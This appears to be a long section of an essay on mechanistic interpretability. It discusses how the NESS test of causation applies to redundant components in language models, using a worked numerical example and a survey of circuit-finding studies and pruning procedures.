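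Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes and using varied prompts to filter out the ones that matter only for a few inputs. To explain a single output, a researcher therefore needs evidence from other prompts to decide which parts of the chain are worth reporting. The NESS test can't be used to decide this, because an accidental influence on this prompt can be just as necessary to a sufficient set as one that the model relies on for every prompt.

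## Whether trained networks contain such redundancy, and how to find the sets

Mueller argued that interpretability researchers miss redundant causes because they usually remove one component at a time, but conceded in the same paper that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found backup heads, but those are cases of preemption. When several components affect the output in the same direction, their effects generally add up, so each changes the output's score by an amount that a careful experiment can measure.

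### Redundant for which outcome?

Mueller's concession is right about the margin. In the running example, each of the 300 components adds 0.02 to the margin, so each is a but-for cause of the margin's exact value and none is redundant for that outcome.

If the outcome is instead the chosen token, and gains are fixed, removing a component changes the token only if its gain is at least as large as the margin. So when contributions are purely additive and the margin exceeds the largest single gain, no component is a but-for cause of the token. This should happen often when a model is confident and many components contribute.

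Redundancy can also appear when contributions pass through a function that flattens out, or *saturates*, such as the one that turns logits into probabilities. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only likely tokens, a logit margin of 3.99 gives "Rome" a probability of 98.18%, and removing one component lowers it by less than 0.04 percentage points. At a margin of zero, the same removal would lower it by 0.5 points, about fourteen times as much.

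Mueller describes two neurons that each activate a third almost fully, so adding the second to the first makes little difference. Saturation can also be complete in the many networks whose neurons output zero whenever their input is below zero. If several earlier components each push such a neuron's input far enough below zero, removing one of them leaves the neuron's output at exactly zero. If the removed component acts only through that neuron, even a perfect measurement of the margin won't detect the removal.

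Which outcome to explain depends on what one wants to know. The token is right for explaining what the model did, since the user sees it and the model takes it as its next input. The margin is better for comparing the sizes of contributions or judging how easily the answer could have changed. If a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the token's probability is the natural outcome, and each of the 300 components raised it slightly.

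A continuous measure can still have this problem. Mueller points out that researchers usually drop every component whose measured effect falls below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05 would again remove all 300 components.

The two kinds of measure can also select different components. *Explaining the Explainer* searched the formula-writing transformer for circuits that produce the logarithm operator. The full model ranked this operator first on 31% of new test formulas. A circuit selected by the operator's score never ranked it first, while one selected by accuracy did so on 66%. Neither circuit matches the model closely, but the results show that a circuit can preserve much of a token's score without preserving the choice of token.

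### Evidence from chosen tokens

Yavuz's experiments on riddles provide some of the missing evidence. For each riddle, he replaced the values of 12 neurons with the values they had on a simpler question. For example, he copied values from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle whose answer is "Scar". In 28 of the 32 cases across three models, changing all 12 made the margin favour the simpler question's answer, which is "Simba" in this example. He then looked for the smallest group within the 12 that was enough to do this.

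One neuron was enough to change the answer in 8 of the 28 cases. The other 20 needed between two and eight neurons, so no single neuron in the group was a but-for cause of the original answer. Each group of 12 included the six strongest of 300 neurons that Yavuz had tested individually, so he is unlikely to have overlooked a neuron that could change the answer alone. The neurons' effects on the margin were close to additive, so Mueller's expectation about additivity seems correct, even though the chosen token was overdetermined.

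Yavuz also found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. It is tempting to read this as a sign of heavy redundancy, but the arithmetic suggests the reverse. These are flip sets, which change the output when someone removes them, and not sufficient sets, which produce it. Suppose that gains are fixed and none is negative:

- Two separate *sufficient* sets must each have a total gain above *T*. All the gains together must then exceed 2*T*, so the margin is larger than *T*.
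- Two separate *flip* sets must each have a total gain at least as large as the margin. All the gains together must then be at least twice the margin, so the margin is no larger than *T*.

One output can't have both separate sufficient sets and separate flip sets. The running example has a margin of 3.99 and a threshold of 2.01, so it has separate sufficient sets, while any two of its flip sets share at least 100 components. Separate flip sets indicate a small margin, and Yavuz's results fit this. He found separate flip sets in 13 of the 15 cases where the margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight.

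#### Several sets that can produce the same token

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) searched directly for sufficient sets. His main model has the same design as GPT-2 small, with 46,080 components, counting each neuron and each of the 64 channels in an attention head separately. At the position where the model makes its prediction, he kept a few components, set all the others to zero, and let the kept ones recompute their values. A set was sufficient if the model still produced the same token.

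The search started with the largest contributors and restored the components that supplied their inputs until the token was reproduced. It then removed every component the set didn't need to reproduce the token. Across 115 predictions, the median set had 8 components. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so 7% of the time. In twelve models trained by other people, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets had between 2 and 16 components.

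Oskin then repeated the search from random starting points. It succeeded about as often and found sets of about the same size, but their members often differed. In a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no component in common. Oskin says this is what an overdetermined prediction should produce. For the median prediction, he also had to remove the 13 largest contributors before the token changed.

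This is the best evidence so far that the redundancy Mueller was looking for exists, though it involves 8 components, compared with 101 in the running example. It also depends on setting everything else to zero, which removes the components that opposed the token along with those that supported it.

#### Evidence against backup circuits

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found much less redundancy. The researchers located circuits for the concept of animacy in four models with up to 4 billion parameters, then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. They measured faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The original circuits scored at least 0.85, while the best replacement scored about 0.0004.

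This is good evidence that these models had no second complete circuit for the task, but it doesn't show that individual components were necessary. If the running example had a threshold of 4.01, a sufficient set would need 201 components. Removing one such set would leave 99, too few to form another, so a search for a backup circuit would find nothing. Yet removing any single component would leave a margin of 1.97, and the model would still output "Rome".

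The amount of redundancy may also change during training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) studied the ability to copy earlier text in models of four sizes. Removing one identified part of a circuit reduced performance to a median of 5% of its original level, while removing an unrelated head did almost nothing. Late in training, however, removing single heads no longer had a clear effect, and the paper concludes that the circuits had spread into redundant copies. The loss of effect alone would be weak evidence for copies, but the earlier success makes it unlikely that the method never worked.

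### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Another way to look for redundancy is to sort connections by how they combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, mainly on the task of supplying the right person's name. They classified the connections (edges) leading into a component as AND gates (all inputs are needed), OR gates (any one input is enough) or ADDER gates (the inputs are added up).

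To separate the types, they ran each circuit-finding method twice. *Noising* damages one edge at a time in a normal run, while denoising restores one at a time in a run on a different prompt. The two results sort the edges as follows:

| | Denoising finds it | Denoising misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Noising finds it** | ADDER | AND |
| **Noising misses it** | OR | discarded |

They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one edge disabled an AND gate, so removing a second did little further damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did considerably more damage than removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect.

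That last result was close to guaranteed, because an edge counts as OR only if noising missed it. The edges' origins are more convincing evidence. Chen and colleagues matched the components with the functions that earlier research had assigned to them, and found that the inputs to an OR gate nearly all came from components with the same function, while inputs to AND gates usually came from components with different functions. We would expect this if the OR inputs are interchangeable copies.

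It is harder to say how common each gate is, because the measured proportions depend mostly on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of edges of each type, whereas a method that optimises all the edges together found far more ADDER edges than the other two. ACDC keeps every edge above a cutoff, but the second method favours edges with large individual effects, and the effect of an AND or OR gate is divided among its inputs. The proportions also depend on how many edges each run keeps. If the noising run keeps more than the denoising run, some ADDER edges look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues assumed that it was best for both runs to keep the same number. In their tests, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which again supports Mueller's point about additivity.

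#### The discarded edges

A test based on the token would put all 300 components of the running example in the table's cell for discarded components. Chen and colleagues used a continuous measure, which should register each contribution, but a cutoff can still discard small ones.

ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently removes each edge whose removal increases the divergence by less than a chosen cutoff. The divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original. Suppose that "Rome" and "Paris" are the only likely tokens and the cutoff is 0.02. Removing the 300 components one by one adds at most about 0.017 to the divergence each time, so ACDC would discard all of them, even though the output flips to "Paris" at the 200th removal. A search for sufficient sets avoids this if it checks the output of the whole remaining set at every step.

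Chen and colleagues also found that ACDC's search order determines which of an OR gate's inputs it keeps. They treat this as a defect, since different runs give different circuits. It is useful for the NESS test, though, because each order can reveal a different sufficient set.

### Which kind of minimal set?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that even a tiny network can contain many such sets. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They required the circuits to be accurate but not minimal, so some of the 85 may contain others.

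Méloux and colleagues see this as a problem for anyone who expects a behaviour to have a single correct explanation. NESS has no such expectation, since a component passes if it belongs to any suitable set. But the test does need the right kind of set. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimal circuit, and each supports a different conclusion about NESS:

| Grade | Requirement | Which members pass the NESS test? |
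|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one member breaks the circuit | That member, under Wright's wording |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one member breaks it | All members, under Wright's wording |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller working circuit lies inside it | All members, under the stricter wording too |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit anywhere has fewer members | All members, but it may miss other causes |

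Interpretability researchers often look for the smallest circuit they can find, but that circuit can leave out components that pass the NESS test. In the earlier example with one gain of 5 and six gains of 1, a search that stops at the smallest circuit finds only the component with gain 5 and misses the six with gain 1, which also pass.

The weaker grades also take less computation to find. Federico Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimal circuits, gave a binary search method that Hadad and colleagues describe and extend. The method puts the components in some order, checks whether the first half is sufficient, and keeps halving the interval until it finds a single component whose addition makes the set sufficient. With 300 components this takes nine runs, and the component it finds passes the NESS test under Wright's wording.

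If sufficiency is monotonic, each order has exactly one such component, so the search also samples the Shapley value. But because each order identifies only one cause, finding all 300 in the running example this way would take about 1,900 random orders on average, or 17,000 runs.

*Greedy pruning* finds many causes at once. It starts with the full network, replaces one component at a time, and restores any component whose replacement changes the output. A single pass needs one run per component. Hadad and colleagues prove that the pass ends with a subset-minimal circuit if sufficiency is monotonic. Otherwise, the researcher can repeat the pass until no more components can be removed, which gives a locally minimal circuit. The number of runs can then grow with the square of the number of components.

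No practical method can list every sufficient set in a large model. Méloux and colleagues, citing Adolfi's work, say that enumerating all possible circuits is computationally intractable. Even when gains are fixed and known exactly, deciding whether one component passes the NESS test can be a hard subset-sum problem.

### Working backwards from the sets that break the output

Hadad and colleagues also search from the opposite direction, starting with flip sets, which they call *blocking sets*. If sufficiency is monotonic, every working circuit shares a member with every blocking set. They rely on this pairing, which also underlies the equivalence with the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

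The algorithm removes components one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger sets, and records each set whose removal breaks the output as a blocking set. It then finds a minimum hitting set, which is the smallest collection of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set recorded so far. If that collection works as a circuit, it is the smallest possible. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and the algorithm goes on to larger blocking sets.

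This works best when a few components matter a lot. Hadad and colleagues stopped at blocking sets of three, and in some runs this produced a working circuit. In the running example, every blocking set has at least 200 members, so testing all the single components, pairs and triples would take 4,500,250 runs and find no blocking set. The smallest hitting set would then be empty, which gives only the trivial lower bound of zero.

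Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a similar approach to compute causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. Their candidate causes are facts about the input, not components inside the network. In one example, a network classifies a loan applicant as high-risk, and a causal model describes how income, expenses and cash flow affect one another.

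High expenses are a cause in this example because changing that fact alone lowers the risk score below the cutoff. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if we hold fixed the fact that the applicant has no unsecured exposure. Since changing either fact can reverse the classification, any set that guarantees the classification must include both, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of these two.

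Their algorithm saves time by grouping many possible changes and calculating the highest and lowest scores the network could give them. If the classification holds even at the lowest score, the algorithm can discard the whole group. It finds every minimal cause. It finished within three minutes whenever the causal model had at most 28 variables, but every run with 34 variables timed out.

The network's size hardly affected the running time, so the obstacle is the number of candidate combinations. Each variable can be part of the cause, part of the contingency or neither, which gives 3²⁸ combinations (about 23 trillion) for 28 variables and about 10¹⁴³ for 300. A researcher could perhaps apply the method to a couple of dozen components chosen in advance, but not to hundreds of weak contributors.

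### How far the sets depend on the replacement

Hadad and colleagues took circuits found by using zeros or averages as replacement values and tested them with their stricter check, which covers a whole range of values. On four small image-recognition networks, only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the network and on whether zeros or averages were used.

Circuits that held over the whole range were about the same size as the others, so robustness required the right components but not many more of them. The percentages may not carry over to language models, which are far larger than the networks tested. But they are a good reason not to assume that a set found by setting components to zero would also hold under a stricter rule.

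In a less strict check of his sets, Oskin filled the rest of the position with the output of a fixed formula instead of zeros. The formula predicts most of what each layer normally adds to the running total. With one search method, the median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the formula. The small size of the sets therefore doesn't depend on zeroing everything else, although this comparison doesn't show that the same components suffice in both cases.

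Strong sufficiency would probably give very different sets. In Oskin's main model, the contributions that lowered the chosen token's logit added up to about 20 times the net contribution, so the positive contributions must have added up to about 21 times the net. If these contributions were fixed, a strongly sufficient set would have to outweigh all the negative ones at once, which would take more than 95% of the positive total. Eight components could hardly supply that much. The true share may be lower, because Oskin's figures concern a single token's logit, and a contribution that lowers that logit and its rival's equally doesn't change the margin between them. Still, a set of eight that works when the suppressors are zeroed can easily fail when they are restored.

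Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built a requirement very close to strong sufficiency into their method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small parts and trained the split so that only a few parts matter for any given input. Every set that includes those few parts must reproduce the model's output, whichever other parts are present.

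Checking every combination of removals is impossible, so an earlier version of the method tested random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging combinations and train the parts so that the network withstands them. They also allow partial removals, which makes their requirement stricter than Halpern's. The method can't show whether a given attention head passes the NESS test, because the parts it creates often span several heads. But a similar search could test a set of heads or neurons that a researcher found by pruning.

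### A procedure using random orders

These results suggest a feasible way to look for NESS causes of a single output, which combines greedy pruning with many random orders:

1. Choose the output, the list of components and the replacement values. Decide whether later components may respond to removals.
2. Run the model with every component on the list at its replacement value. If it still gives the same output, choose different replacement values, because the empty set is already sufficient.
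3. Put the components in a random order and prune them greedily, keeping each replacement only if the model still gives the same output. Repeat the pass until no single removal is possible.
4. Record the remaining set, then repeat step 3 with new orders.
5. Count how many of the recorded sets contain each component.

Each component in a recorded set has passed the NESS test, under Wright's wording and the chosen replacement, because in the last round of pruning the set was sufficient and became insufficient without that component. This holds even when sufficiency isn't monotonic, so a researcher doesn't need to establish monotonicity first.

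In the running example, each order removes the first 199 components and keeps the last 101. Any one component has about a one-in-three chance of being kept, so after ten orders about five of the 300 would not yet have appeared in any set. After twenty, there would probably be none. Twenty orders take about 6,000 runs of the model to find the sets, plus up to 2,000 more to confirm that nothing else can be removed, which is practical for heads or a selected group of neurons. For tens of thousands of components, one could remove them in batches, as Oskin does, and test individual components only near the end.

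To test strong sufficiency, the researcher can keep all the suppressors at their actual values and prune only the other components. With fixed gains this test is exact, because any set's worst case is having every suppressor present. In a real network it is only a first check, and the researcher should also try restoring combinations of the removed components. A single failure shows that the set isn't strongly sufficient, but it can't be proved strongly sufficient by any number of successes.

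Mueller recommended building small models with known redundancy and testing search methods on them first. That would be easy here, since a search method applied to a network with the gains of the running example should find sets of exactly 101 components.

Researchers can also treat the redundant parts as a single candidate cause. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* argues that researchers should remove a feature's whole direction from the running total, which takes the feature away from every neuron that carries it. If the 300 components all carried the same feature, the feature would then be an ordinary but-for cause. This takes much less computation than searching for sets and is probably the better way to find out whether the feature mattered, but it doesn't show which neurons were causes.

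#### What the counts mean

Mechanistic Validity is a website that organises the kinds of evidence interpretability researchers use. Its page *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* describes a planned tool that would produce a similar count. The tool, based on Mackie's account, would find the minimal sufficient sets and report how many contain each component. The May 2026 copy lists the script as an unimplemented stub.

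The page also mistakenly describes a component that appears in exactly one minimal sufficient set as fragile and lacking a backup. Suppose two components each have a gain of 2.5 and *T* is 2. Each forms a minimal sufficient set alone, so each appears in exactly one set, yet each is a complete backup for the other. A component is indispensable when it appears in *every* minimal sufficient set.

The running example has about 8 × 10⁸¹ minimal sufficient sets, too many to count one by one. A sample can estimate the share of sets that contain a component, but the estimate depends on how the search chooses them. Random orders give every component an equal chance at each position. A search that begins with the largest contributors, as Oskin's usually does, will tend to build its sets from them and leave out weak contributors that would also pass the test.

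#### Components that never appear

A component that appears in any recorded set passes the NESS test, but one that appears in none may also pass, because the random orders tried may not have produced a set that includes it. If a component is missing from all 20 recorded sets, the chance that a random order would include it could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Very weak components are especially easy to miss. In the example from earlier, an extra component with a gain of 0.0001 sits beside 300 gains that vary slightly around 0.02. Pruning keeps the extra component only if earlier removals have brought the total to within 0.0001 of the threshold. That happens in roughly one order in 600, so trying 20 orders would have about a 3% chance of finding it. Placing the component last in every order would raise the rate to about one in 200.

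In the example with gains of 5, 5 and 1 and a threshold of 4.5, the component with a gain of 1 would also be missing from all 20 sets. It fails the NESS test because no sufficient set needs it, but the sample would not distinguish it from the extra component, which passes.

To show that a component fails the NESS test, a researcher must rule out every possible set. With fixed gains, the pass condition and the list of reachable totals are enough to do this. When components respond to one another, that arithmetic is no longer reliable, and the researcher can report only how many of the orders tried left the component out.
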